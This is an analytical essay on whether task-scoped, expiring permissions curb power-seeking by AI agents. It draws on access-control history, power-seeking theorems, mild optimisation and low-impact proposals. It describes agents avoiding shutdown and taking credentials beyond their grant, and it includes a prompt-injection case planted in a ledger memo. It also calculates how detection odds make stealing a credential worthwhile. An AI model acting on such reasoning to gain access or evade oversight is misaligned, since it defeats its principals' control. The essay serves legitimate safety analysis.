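# Task-scoped authority as a limit on AI power-seeking

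## What is task-scoped authority, and what is it supposed to prevent?

Task-scoped authority means giving an AI agent only the permissions its current task needs and withdrawing them when the task ends. The usual alternative is to give the agent every permission it might ever need at setup and leave them all in place. Security engineers favour task scoping because it limits the damage an attacker or a mistake can do. It is also relevant to an older worry in AI safety, power-seeking, which is the tendency of a goal-directed system to gather resources and control because they help with almost any goal.

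An agent is a program built around an AI model, usually a large language model, that makes plans and carries them out with little supervision. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by cyber security agencies from five countries, lists its other parts as software tools, outside sources of data, a memory and some way of planning. An agent also has permission to act on other systems. If it has access to a payment system, it can pay an invoice it has misread, whereas a chatbot would only give someone a wrong answer.

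In what follows, the principal is always the person or organisation that delegates authority to the agent and on whose behalf it acts. Usage varies elsewhere. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, used the word for any entity that receives authorisations, and Microsoft, in its 2026 security advice, treats the agent itself as a principal in the same sense. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, count five layers of principals: the human user, the operator, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tool that carries out the action.

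A permission is a direct right to act on a particular object, such as reading one file. Authority is wider, since it includes everything an agent can bring about through other programs and people. An agent holds a standing permission because of its identity or role, whether or not the current task needs it. With a task-scoped grant, the principal issues a permission for one task, limits it to what that task needs, and withdraws it at the end. Such a grant can be as narrow as permission to transfer $100 to Bob, which *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) contrasts with the kind of general permission to make bank transfers that web services issue today.

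Task-scoped authority is based on the rule of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted every program and every user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly to limit the damage a program can do when it goes wrong. They added that the rule reduces unintended interactions between privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody suspects misuse. Their example was the military's "need-to-know" rule. This rationale does not address a program that tries to expand its own privileges, which is the case that matters for power-seeking.

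The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the danger of standing permissions with an invented company that puts an agent in charge of procurement. To avoid friction, the company gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at deployment. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent relies on and gains all of the agent's access. The attacker can rewrite contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent causes harm without any attacker: told to maximise a system's uptime, it disables security updates because they require reboots.

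An agent's permissions also grow over time. Microsoft describes a common pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad read-only role because that is quick. Later, the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds and grants it wider permissions than the repairs require, and hardly anyone goes back to narrow them.

### Why organisations grant permissions by role

Least privilege doesn't specify whether "the job" is a single piece of work or a post that somebody holds for ten years. Organisations mostly settled on the post. Ferraiolo and Kuhn, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formalised this arrangement in *Role-Based Access Controls* (1992). In their hospital example, a doctor can prescribe drugs, and a pharmacist can dispense them but not prescribe them. They described applying least privilege as identifying a user's job, finding the minimum privileges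 it requires, and limiting the user to those privileges.

Role-based access control appealed to organisations because it was easy to administer. What each role may do changes slowly, so once an administrator has decided it, the remaining work is assigning roles to people. The administrator gives a newcomer an existing role, swaps one role for another when an employee changes jobs, and removes all of a person's roles when they leave. Ferraiolo and Kuhn thought this "the only logical choice" for an organisation with high turnover. NIST's later web page, *Role Based Access Control (RBAC)*, gives the lower cost of administration as the reason the model became predominant. The drawback is that a role has to cover everything its holder might do in a year, most of which is irrelevant on any given afternoon.

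In *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, Thomas and Sandhu (1997) modeled permissions on the signature on a paper form, which approves a particular activity for a limited time. They warned that permissions not tied to the work in this way will probably stay on long after it ends. Preventing this by hand would require an administrator to track the progress of every running task, which they called impossible. They proposed turning permissions on and off automatically in workflows that someone had already broken down into formal steps. Much office work is never formalized this way, and it would have been impractical to change an accountant's permissions each time she moved from one spreadsheet to the next.

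Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that agents remove this obstacle. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, whereas a human worker's tasks reach her through meetings, phone calls and habit. A second program can therefore read the agent's task and work out a set of permissions before the agent starts. On this account, the process takes milliseconds and no longer requires a ticket and somebody's attention.

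Noyan also compared limiting an agent's permissions by role with limiting them by task, using 600 synthetic tasks from six departments of a fictional company and fifteen permissions weighted by how dangerous they are. The baseline was an agent that always holds all fifteen permissions. On the 100 tasks set aside for testing, confining the agent to its department's role removed 27.9% of the weighted exposure. Adding a program that chose permissions for each task raised the reduction to 84.4%, which means task scoping removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under roles.

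The 84.4% figure somewhat overstates the method's success because it counts every permission removed, including those the task needed. About 23% of the test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Every test task was also legitimate, so the experiment measures how much unused access the method removes in ordinary use. It doesn't test how the method handles task descriptions written to deceive it.

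In practice, roles and task grants can coexist. A document from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends both role-based identity management and credentials that expire when the job is complete. Microsoft advises customers to keep an agent's identity stable, so that somebody can own it and shut it down, but to make extra rights temporary. The role then sets an outer limit, with narrower task grants inside it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which had more than a hundred contributors from 13 countries, emphasizes the task. Its companion report on agents advises developers to scope permissions to the current task rather than to a persistent agent identity. The report lists least privilege first among ten principles for managing agents, as one of the clearest points of agreement in the field, though it does not yet have the force of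 regulation.

### The life of one grant

Suppose an accountant tells an agent to reconcile two ledgers, that is, to compare them line by line and report the entries that do not match.

If the agent runs on the finance department's standing credentials, it can read and change every ledger the company keeps, open the payroll, send email from the department's address and release payments, because people in finance do all of this. It also has this access before and after the task. If the agent runs on a task-scoped grant, with the same model and instruction, it gets read access to two files for one hour. It cannot write to anything, so it gives its findings in its reply to the accountant.

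The grant begins with the accountant's instruction, which something other than the agent has to turn into a list of permissions. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock describes a design from the internet company Cloudflare in which a person writes a template once for each kind of task, stating for example which tables a reconciliation may read. When a task starts, the system takes the overlap between the template and what the accountant is entitled to do, then applies any rules set by the data's owners. The agent can ask for less access than this but can't expand the grant.

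The system then issues a credential, a piece of data recording that this agent acts for this accountant on this task and may access these two files until a certain time. In Silverlock's design, the credential works only with a key, so a thief who copied the credential alone could not use it. The harness, the ordinary software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, holds the key, and the model never does.

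As the agent works, the harness checks every action against the grant. It lets the agent read either ledger but blocks it from altering one or opening a third file. Silverlock gives the example of a similar nightly reconciliation with a ten-minute limit. Somebody has planted a sentence in a ledger memo telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case at an outside payment processor. The agent tries to do this, but the attempt fails. The original grant covered support cases, but the system withdrew that right before letting protected data reach the model. Permissions in this design can only shrink while a task runs, so if the work needs more, someone has to authorise a new task.

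The grant then expires when the hour is up or when the agent finishes, whichever comes first. Thomas and Sandhu described much the same sequence in 1997, in which an authorisation lies dormant until a task invokes it, becomes valid, may be put on hold, and finally becomes invalid. They also gave permissions a usage count, so that one could run out after a set number of uses as well as after a set time. Microsoft observes that without a mechanism to enforce expiry, temporary access becomes permanent.

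If the hour runs out when the agent has checked only half the entries, the system can either stop the agent and waste the work, or let it continue and weaken the limit. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same dilemma in revoking access to a file that someone is using, and they called changes to authorisation during use "a severe complication" for all protection systems.

Expiry also doesn't undo what happened during the hour. The agent has read both ledgers, and anything it saved to a memory file or put in its report outlasts the permission. Under a wider grant, so would any account it had opened or code it had left running. Below, "carry-over" refers to all of these lasting effects.

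### Three claims about what scoping achieves

The case for task scoping often runs together three claims that can come apart:

1. Scoping limits what an agent can do at any one moment.
2. Scoping limits what an agent can accumulate across many tasks.
3. Scoping weakens an agent's motive to accumulate.

Each calls for its own kind of evidence, and the sections that follow test all three.

The limit on what an agent can do at one moment has the most direct support. An agent with read access to two files cannot use that access to release a payment, whatever leads it to try. Noyan argues that nobody can misuse a credential that is not there, so the protection should hold however capable the agent becomes. This is persuasive to the extent that the limits are enforced. Noyan also assumes that the program choosing the permissions, the service issuing the credentials and the software directing the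 agent are sound, and concedes that an attacker who tampers with the task description can get the agent more access than it should have.

Accumulation depends on what carries over from one grant to the next. An agent that reconciles the ledgers every night for a year receives 365 modest grants, each of which expires by morning. If it keeps notes, by the end of the year it knows more about the company's finances than any single night's access would have shown it. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on authorisation for agents and name limits on this kind of aggregation as one of the two main unsolved problems. Noyan also leaves open the case in which an agent widens its scope over several steps.

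Access control was never meant to establish an agent's motives. Silverlock counts it as a strength of the reconciliation example that nothing in it relied on the model behaving well. But because such a control works whatever the agent wants, we can't infer from it alone what the agent wants. An agent whose task ends within the hour may have little use for wider access, or it may have more reason to seek it because it has so little access. Which is likelier depends on why an agent would seek power.

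## Why might an AI agent seek more power than its task needs?

The usual answer in AI safety is that power is useful whatever an agent's goal is, so an agent can want it without malice or a love of control. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) used the example of a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot has a reason to prevent anyone from unplugging it, because that would end its games. It also has a reason to take extra energy and hardware, because they would help it play, and its goal gives it no reason to care whose they are. Omohundro expected the same of any sufficiently powerful system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever its goal or internal design.

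The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, lists the means Bostrom had in mind: self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Later authors often group these together as forms of power. The argument has four steps:

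1. An agent has a goal and chooses the actions that best serve it.
2. For most goals, staying in operation and having more resources and options makes success likelier.
3. A capable agent will notice this.
4. So it will acquire resources and options unless something stops it.

If an agent reconciling two ledgers for an accountant cares only about explaining every unmatched entry, access to the bank's own records would help, and so would a second hour or permission to email a supplier about a puzzling invoice. A conscientious human bookkeeper might want the same things, but they go beyond the authority the agent was given.

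Omohundro defended the first step with an argument from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, paying for every trip and ending up no better off. An agent avoids such losses if it maximises expected utility, which is the average value it places on possible outcomes, weighted by probability. Omohundro therefore thought self-improving systems would turn themselves into agents of this kind. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, adopts the same model of an agent but is sceptical of this defence of it. Most of the controversy, however, is about the fourth step, because it includes the condition "unless something stops it", and many things could stop an agent. It might value other things, the drawbacks of acquiring power might be too great, or it might lack access.

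### A mathematical version

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to replace the intuition with a proof. They used a Markov decision process, a simplified world with a finite number of states. In each state the agent chooses an action, which leads to another state either with certainty or with fixed odds. Each state has a reward, a number for how well it serves the agent's goal, so changing the goal changes the rewards but not the states. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. An optimal policy collects the most total reward, with a discount rate setting how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

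They then defined the power of a state as how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, γ is the discount rate and R is a reward function drawn from a range of possibilities. V\* is the total reward an optimal policy would collect from s onwards, and E is the average over those reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

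Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever receives that state's reward, which averages 1/2. If it can choose between two states and stay in the better one, it receives the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With n states to choose from, the average is n/(n + 1). Power in this sense rises with the number of options, and we can calculate it without knowing the agent's actual rewards.

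To find out whether an optimal agent would seek power, Turner and colleagues considered the different ways a set of rewards could be assigned to states. If an agent must end up permanently in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, there are six ways to assign three different rewards to those states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, so an optimal agent avoids it in the other four. With a thousand final states, shutdown would get the highest reward in only one of every thousand assignments.

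The general proof pairs up reward functions. It applies when one action leads to a region of the world that contains a relabelled copy of the region another action leads to, and the agent has no other way into either. For every reward function that favours the smaller region, swapping the rewards between matching states produces one that favours the larger. At least as many reward functions therefore favour the larger region as the smaller, and in this sense most goals make it optimal to keep options open. Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with Pac-Man, keeping the rules of the maze but replacing the usual score with arbitrary rewards. If a ghost is about to kill the player on the left, most reward functions make it better to go another way, at least for an agent that cares about its average reward over the long run, because a dead player stays on the "game over" screen while a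 living one can still reach thousands of other outcomes.

Turner and colleagues proved less than their paper's title may suggest. Their theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can fully observe, whereas real systems learn policies that are rarely optimal. The proof extends to avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They also give an example in which seeking power is usually a mistake. One path keeps three final states within reach and has a power of 3/4, while another keeps only two of them and has a power of 2/3. The second path is still optimal with probability 2/3, because the first is a detour unless the agent prefers the state that only the first path can reach.

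Later work has tried to describe trained systems more closely. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar argued in 2023 that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if it has learned one of the goals compatible with its training. But *The Veto Variable* also cites Turner's caution that trained policies do not optimise reward. A theorem about the best way to collect reward may therefore tell us little about a language model trained with reward.

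### Why useful things may not be worth pursuing

Even if power would help with most goals, most agents wouldn't necessarily pursue it, because that decision also depends on how much time and effort the attempt would take, how likely it is to fail and what else the agent could be doing. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful but is unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because the money isn't worth the time. Likewise, an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way to the shop.

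Gallow considered an agent with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. In a single choice between two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. Over a wider range of decisions, Gallow found that it leans towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires and give it more choices later, but has no general bias towards acquiring resources. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, disputes the general claim that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

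Gallow's conclusion differs from that of Turner and colleagues partly because Gallow lets the agent have preferences about how it reaches an outcome as well as about the outcome itself. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might therefore prefer not to take a break to seize more computers. This assumption seems to me more realistic for language models, which often receive instructions about how to do a job as well as what to produce.

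*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines the use of the instrumental convergence thesis to argue that power-seeking AI could permanently disempower humanity. In one version, Joe Carlsmith argues that powerful AI agents will become feasible by 2070 and that there will be strong incentives to build them. He also argues that it will be much harder to build agents with the right goals than agents with the wrong goals that still look attractive to deploy. On his account, some of the latter will seek power over people, and this will scale up until humanity has lost control entirely, resulting in an existential catastrophe.

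Instrumental convergence supports the part of this argument about wrong goals and power-seeking. Thorstad objects that its defenders shift between claims of very different strength: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many agents would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad has many uses for money, for example, but wouldn't rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

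One common defence of the strong claim is that developers will fail to give agents the right goals. Small failures are easy to find. Researchers rewarded one agent for having few visibly dry tomato plants, and it put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. But an agent can have slightly wrong goals, such as overvaluing green tea, without being dangerous. The catastrophic conclusion requires an agent that cares far too little about disempowering people, or cares so much about something else that this outweighs the harm. Thorstad thinks the known examples, which often involve very simple systems, don't show that errors will grow this large. Language models understand a good deal of morality, and when Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. I put little weight on that refusal, because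 a conversation doesn't establish what an agent would do with real tools. Experiments that give agents such tools are a better guide.

Thorstad's objections to the theorems are stronger. Turner and colleagues' result about shutdown would help explain why an agent bent on domination would be hard to stop, but not why it would want to dominate anyone. Power in their sense is also compatible with benevolence, since an agent that wants to save the whales would want to be in a good position to do so.

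Thorstad also questions the counting of states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it, which would give designers an easy way to neutralise dangerous agents. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all these states as much the same. But then the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour, and the argument that agents will tend to avoid shutdown relied on that number. For the same reason, nobody can measure a real agent's power just by listing its permissions, because the answer depends on how the modeller divides the world into states.

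An agent that values shutdown most will shut itself down, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it do otherwise. Those rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them. Thorstad compares this with a person who could either help an old lady across the street or rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but that doesn't make a well-brought-up person likely to do so. Turner and colleagues partly concede the point. They treat their result as what happens by default under an arbitrary reward function, and they note that designers usually try to specify a good one.

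I think Thorstad shows that the theorems don't establish a catastrophe. But the weaker claims also matter to someone deciding what an agent should be able to access. A procurement agent that takes over a second department's budget to meet its targets has sought power in a way its employer would want to prevent, even if it has no interest in ruling the world.

### When power predicts behaviour

Tarsney defends a moderate version of the thesis and works out where it stops being useful. Tarsney models the agent's choices as a decision tree, a branching sequence of choices and chance events that leads to final outcomes. Each strategy gives those outcomes a set of probabilities, called a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney assumes only that the agent cares about some outcomes more than others and that we have no reason to expect it to favour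 any particular one. The earlier theorems needed more specific assumptions. For instance, Benson-Tilsen and Soares modelled an agent that allocates resources between separate regions of its world in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

Tarsney proves that an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose an option that offers every lottery over outcomes that another option does, plus some extra ones. If the wider range extends beyond the narrower one in every direction, the agent will choose it with probability 1 and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. A large gain in money or computing power might come close to meeting this condition. These results give some support to the old claims that agents tend to seek survival and information, because an agent that is still running can usually choose to do nothing, and one that has learned something can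 usually ignore it.

Real choices are rarely this simple, because taking one path usually closes off others. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and can choose between two kinds of influence over them. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. If the agent would be happy with anything except a single disaster, it should take the first, because the second leaves a 1 in 12 chance of that disaster and the first leaves none. An agent that wants only one of the ten outcomes should take the second, which raises its chance of success from 1 in 9 to 1 in 4. Neither kind is more powerful in a sense that would let us predict the agent's choice without knowing its goal. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no complete ranking of options by power allows such predictions.

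Which permissions an agent would prefer also depends on what it is trying to do. Access to the payroll and access to the company's email, for example, are useful for different things. Noyan's danger weights are a reasonable way to rank permissions by harm to a company, but they don't measure how much an agent would want each one.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility could do better, whether it is easy or hard to please, so there is no need to rank different kinds of power. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, and such an agent may give up a lot or take large risks to get it, unless it already expects to do very well without that power. In a world where many agents and institutions keep one another in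 check, seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things, so instrumental convergence is much less useful for predicting what an agent will do.

### What permissions change

All these arguments depend on which options an agent can reach, and permissions change those options. Taking away a permission removes some routes between states in Turner and colleagues' model, and lotteries in Tarsney's. An hour of read access to two ledgers doesn't bring an agent close to absolute power, so that grant alone does not create the situation in which Tarsney thinks power-seeking is most predictable.

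A narrow grant of access and a wider one that includes it are unusually easy to rank. An agent with access to two ledgers and the payroll can do everything it could do with the ledgers alone, and more. If the wider grant has no drawback for the agent, such as closer supervision, Tarsney's result applies directly, and an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to prefer it.

What an agent can reach also depends on its skill. Turner and colleagues compare agents with different knowledge of the same small world, which has five final states. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a power of 1/2. One that knows how to reach three of the states has 3/4, and one that knows how to reach all five has 5/6. A company that upgrades a model without changing its permissions may therefore give the agent more authority, because a better model can find indirect effects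 that its predecessor missed.

Omohundro was pessimistic about barriers for a similar reason. He predicted in his talk that a system with a reason to modify itself would treat restrictions on access to its own code as "problems to solve", perhaps by building other agents to do what it could not. A well-enforced permission check can still stop such a system, but if the accountant approves almost every request, the agent can get access to the payroll by asking, even when its current grant excludes it.

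Restricting an agent can also make each additional option more valuable to it. In the simple case with random rewards, going from one available state to two raises power from 1/2 to 2/3, a gain of 1/6, while going from nine to ten raises it by only 1/110. A narrowly limited agent therefore has more to gain from a little extra access, provided that access helps with its goal. If two files are enough to finish the job, a third may be worth nothing to it, so the effect on its motives depends on how much access the task needs as well as how much the agent has been granted.

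## Does a narrow, temporary grant weaken the motive to seek power?

A narrow, temporary grant can weaken only some motives to seek power. If an agent knows that its access will expire, acquiring extra access now is less useful for later. Expiry doesn't affect its reasons for wanting more access now, and an agent that plans ahead can look for gains that outlast the grant.

In an essay on when AI systems would have reason to seek power, Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an agent wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do. Task-scoped authority is a form of option control. Carlsmith thinks AI safety researchers have focused too much on extreme versions of each, such as making an agent so well-meaning that we could trust it with any amount of power. People usually behave well because of a mixture of the two. Locks and police make theft harder, and most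 of us also learned as children not to steal.

Limiting an agent's permissions doesn't limit its goal. An accountant's agent might have read access to two ledgers for an hour and still have the goal of making the company's books as accurate as possible, which it could pursue forever. Another agent might have access to every system in the company when its only goal is to reconcile two ledgers. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes limiting goals directly, with "agency sliders" that control how rigidly an agent holds its preferences, how independently it operates and how long its goals persist. Nobody has yet validated this across different kinds of agent.

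### Goals that limited effort can finish

The idea of giving an AI system bounded goals owes a lot to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote about it on the online encyclopedia Arbital. His concern was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AGI that carries out a series of limited orders from people instead of pursuing long-term aims of its own. Such a system needs only enough power for the job at hand. It can also ask its users questions as it works, although Yudkowsky and the researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about how much human involvement is practical. Explaining how to cure cancer without killing the patients would be difficult, but it may be easier than explaining everything people value.

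"Task" has a technical meaning here. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines it as a goal that an agent can achieve as fully as possible by working on a limited part of the world, for a limited time, with limited effort. Once the agent has finished a task, more effort doesn't achieve the goal any more fully. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because more effort always produces more paperclips.

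Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* uses the example of an agent told to paint every car on Earth pink. The agent should not want to control more resources than the painting requires, and it should ask its user before taking on new ones. This is close to the rule of least privilege, but it applies to what the agent wants rather than the permissions it has.

It is hard to write down a goal with this property. Yudkowsky's example is the broomstick in Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which Mickey Mouse orders to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm and 0 otherwise. The job involves one cauldron and one deadline, and no outcome can score more than 1. But if the broomstick maximises its expected score, it maximises the probability that the cauldron is full enough, and it can never be certain of that.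 Its cameras might be faulty, or its memory might be wrong. Another bucket of water makes success slightly more likely, so it keeps pouring until the workshop floods.

If an agent reconciling ledgers maximises the probability of having found every mismatch, it has a reason to keep rechecking the entries and to start extra copies of itself to check its work. A deadline limits how long it can do this but not how hard it tries before then.

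One fix lets the broomstick accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of success, so it can choose one, carry it out and stop. But flooding the workshop also meets the threshold, as does filling the cauldron and then destroying the world after 1 pm. Mild optimisation is meant to prevent the excess effort, and low impact is meant to prevent the excess side effects.

### Mild optimisation

A mild optimiser stops when a result is good enough. The simplest kind is a satisficer, which picks any plan above a threshold. *Soft optimizer* points out that building a maximiser may itself be such a plan. A language model agent could do something similar by handing its job to a second agent with instructions to succeed at any cost. This would take the first agent very little effort, and a satisficer's threshold does not rule it out. The worry goes back to at least 2011, when Stuart Armstrong published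 the post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, which is listed in GreaterWrong's *Mild Optimization* index.

A quantilizer, proposed by Jessica Taylor, is more resistant to this problem. It starts with a set of actions that people consider safe on the whole, ranks them by how well they should serve the goal, and picks at random from the top portion. Suppose the set contains 1,000 equally likely actions a careful bookkeeper might take, including borrowing a colleague's password. A maximiser that ranks this action first will always take it, while a quantilizer that picks from the best 100 will take it only 1% of the time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to choosing from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, and raises the question of how to find a trustworthy set of actions. Records of how people really work might include many unsafe actions, such as borrowing passwords.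 A quantilizer may also do badly when good results require something unusual.

Mild optimisation doesn't remove the statistical tendency behind the power-seeking theorems either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended those results to satisficers and to quantilizers that start from a uniform distribution over outcomes. In one of its examples, a Pac-Man player can die, reach a cherry or reach an apple. These outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and the player picks at random from those worth at least 3. Averaged across the six possible orders, it survives two-thirds of the time, as often as a maximiser would.

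However, a player that ignored the values and picked an outcome at random would also survive two-thirds of the time, because two of the three outcomes require survival. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that a mild optimiser would make extreme efforts to gain power. It also doesn't refute Taylor's proposal, which depends on starting from a trusted set of actions rather than a uniform one.

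*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, raises the more practical objection that weaker optimisation would make an agent worse at planning and carrying out everything it does, so the safety gained would not justify the loss in performance. Some researchers still pursue the general idea, and *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* argues that agents should not maximise an objective at all.

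### Low impact

A low-impact agent tries to do its job while changing little else. "Avoid large side effects" might be easier to specify than a complete list of bad ones, but *Low impact* describes several ways in which simple definitions fail. If the agent counts everything its actions affect, every plan gets the same enormous penalty, because any action slightly affects almost everything. An agent that cures cancer also lowers the death rate, and it might kill people to restore the old rate if it treats the drop as a side effect to cancel out. Exempting all the consequences of success would permit too much, since the agent could then paint a car with pink machines that keep copying themselves.

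Attainable utility preservation is a version of low impact that bears directly on power. As Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, explain, the designer chooses some auxiliary goals besides the agent's main one and penalises actions that change how well the agent could pursue them:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here s is the agent's situation, a is the action it is considering and a₀ is a baseline action, such as doing nothing. Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after a given action. The designer scales the total, multiplies it by a number λ and subtracts the result from the agent's ordinary reward. A payroll credential would help with many goals unrelated to reconciling ledgers, so taking it would incur a large penalty even if the agent never used it. The formula penalises losses of ability as well as gains.

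Overman and Bayati identify three limitations of the original method. Someone has to work out the best achievable result for every auxiliary goal, the method offers no principled way to choose λ for a desired level of safety, and it sets no guaranteed limit on how often the agent will do something harmful. Their adaptation replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from overseers, such as smaller models, and adjusts λ as the agent works.

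An impact penalty that applies to each task separately leaves another gap. Suppose an agent builds a backup of itself during one task, and the backup would take over if the agent stopped working. On the next task, the agent can reason that its work has no impact, because the backup would do the job anyway. The backup reasons the same way. If the designer instead makes the agent consider its impact across tasks, the agent may try to influence which tasks people give it.

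### What an extra credential is worth

Permissions can affect an agent's choices even if nobody manages to limit its goals. In an example with invented numbers, an agent has a 0.90 chance of completing its current task, and success is worth 1 to it. An extra credential, which it isn't supposed to have, would raise that chance to 0.99 and would also be worth 0.05 on each of ten later tasks.

Taking the credential is worth 0.09 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.59 if the agent can keep it, but only 0.09 if it expires with the task.

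As Thorstad emphasises, an agent may still not pursue something that would help it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the company catches the agent, which would cost the agent 1. The expected loss is then 0.10. To keep the sums simple, assume the agent gets the benefit of the credential whether or not the company catches it. Taking a lasting credential is worth 0.49 after subtracting the expected loss, but taking an expiring one is worth −0.01, so the agent does better to leave it alone. These results depend on the assumptions:

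| Situation | Benefit | Benefit minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| The credential lasts | 0.59 | +0.49 |
| The credential expires | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| It expires, and the chance of detection is 5% | 0.09 | +0.04 |
| It expires, but the chance of success without it is only 0.50 | 0.49 | +0.39 |
| It expires, but the agent keeps data worth 0.02 on each later task | 0.29 | +0.19 |
| It lasts, but the agent cares only about this task | 0.09 | −0.01 |

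To deter theft, the company would have to catch the agent more than 59% of the time if the credential lasts, but just over 9% of the time is enough if it expires. Stealing the credential again for each task to get the later benefits would also leave the agent worse off on average, because each theft would gain it 0.05 and carry an expected loss of 0.10.

But expiry affects the agent's motives only to the extent that the agent expects the credential to be revoked. The margin in the original example is small, because taking the credential becomes worthwhile again if the agent thinks there is more than a 2% chance that the company will forget to revoke it.

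An overly narrow grant can also create a motive to take more access. When the agent has only a 0.50 chance of success with the access it has, the credential is worth taking for the current task alone. Carlsmith makes the more general point that whether an agent breaks the rules depends partly on how satisfied it would be if it followed them. Programs that choose permissions sometimes leave out one the task needs, as Noyan's did. A company that wants to reduce the motive to take more access should therefore make its grants brief but sufficient for the work.

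A satisficer wouldn't necessarily behave better here. If it requires a 0.95 chance of success, its legitimate access isn't enough, but the credential is. If it requires only 0.90, it doesn't need the credential but has no reason to refuse it either, unless its goal accounts for the risk of getting caught or includes a preference for staying within its authority.

### Agents that care only about the current task

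The last row of the table describes an agent with no interest in later tasks. The credential is worth 0.09 to this agent whether or not it expires. The 0.50 reduction in value from expiry applies only to agents with longer-lasting goals.

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a setup that would make outside power useless to a theoretical agent. The agent works in episodes, in a sealed room with a human operator who gives it rewards, and it tries to maximise only its reward for the current episode. When the operator asks to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent receives nothing for any steps that remain. The agent can influence the outside world only through the operator, and by the time the operator leaves, that episode's rewards can no longer change.

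This argument needs both the room and the short-sighted goal. If the agent cared about later episodes, it could persuade the operator to do something outside the room that would help it in a later episode. If it cared only about the current episode but could act on the outside world, it might seize control of its rewards before the episode ended. Task-scoped permissions usually isolate an agent much less than the room does. For example, an agent with email access can affect people and other systems long before its task ends.

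The agent also has to believe that outside power is useless. Cohen and colleagues worried that it might treat its reward as whatever number the computer had stored, and trick the operator into having somebody alter that number later. To prevent this, they made the agent favour models of the world that use little memory during an episode, because they assumed that tracking the outside world takes extra memory. They prove that if this preference is strong enough, the agent will probably lose any interest in outside power eventually. The proof gives no firm guarantee about how the agent behaves before then, and the agent would need far too much computation to run in practice.

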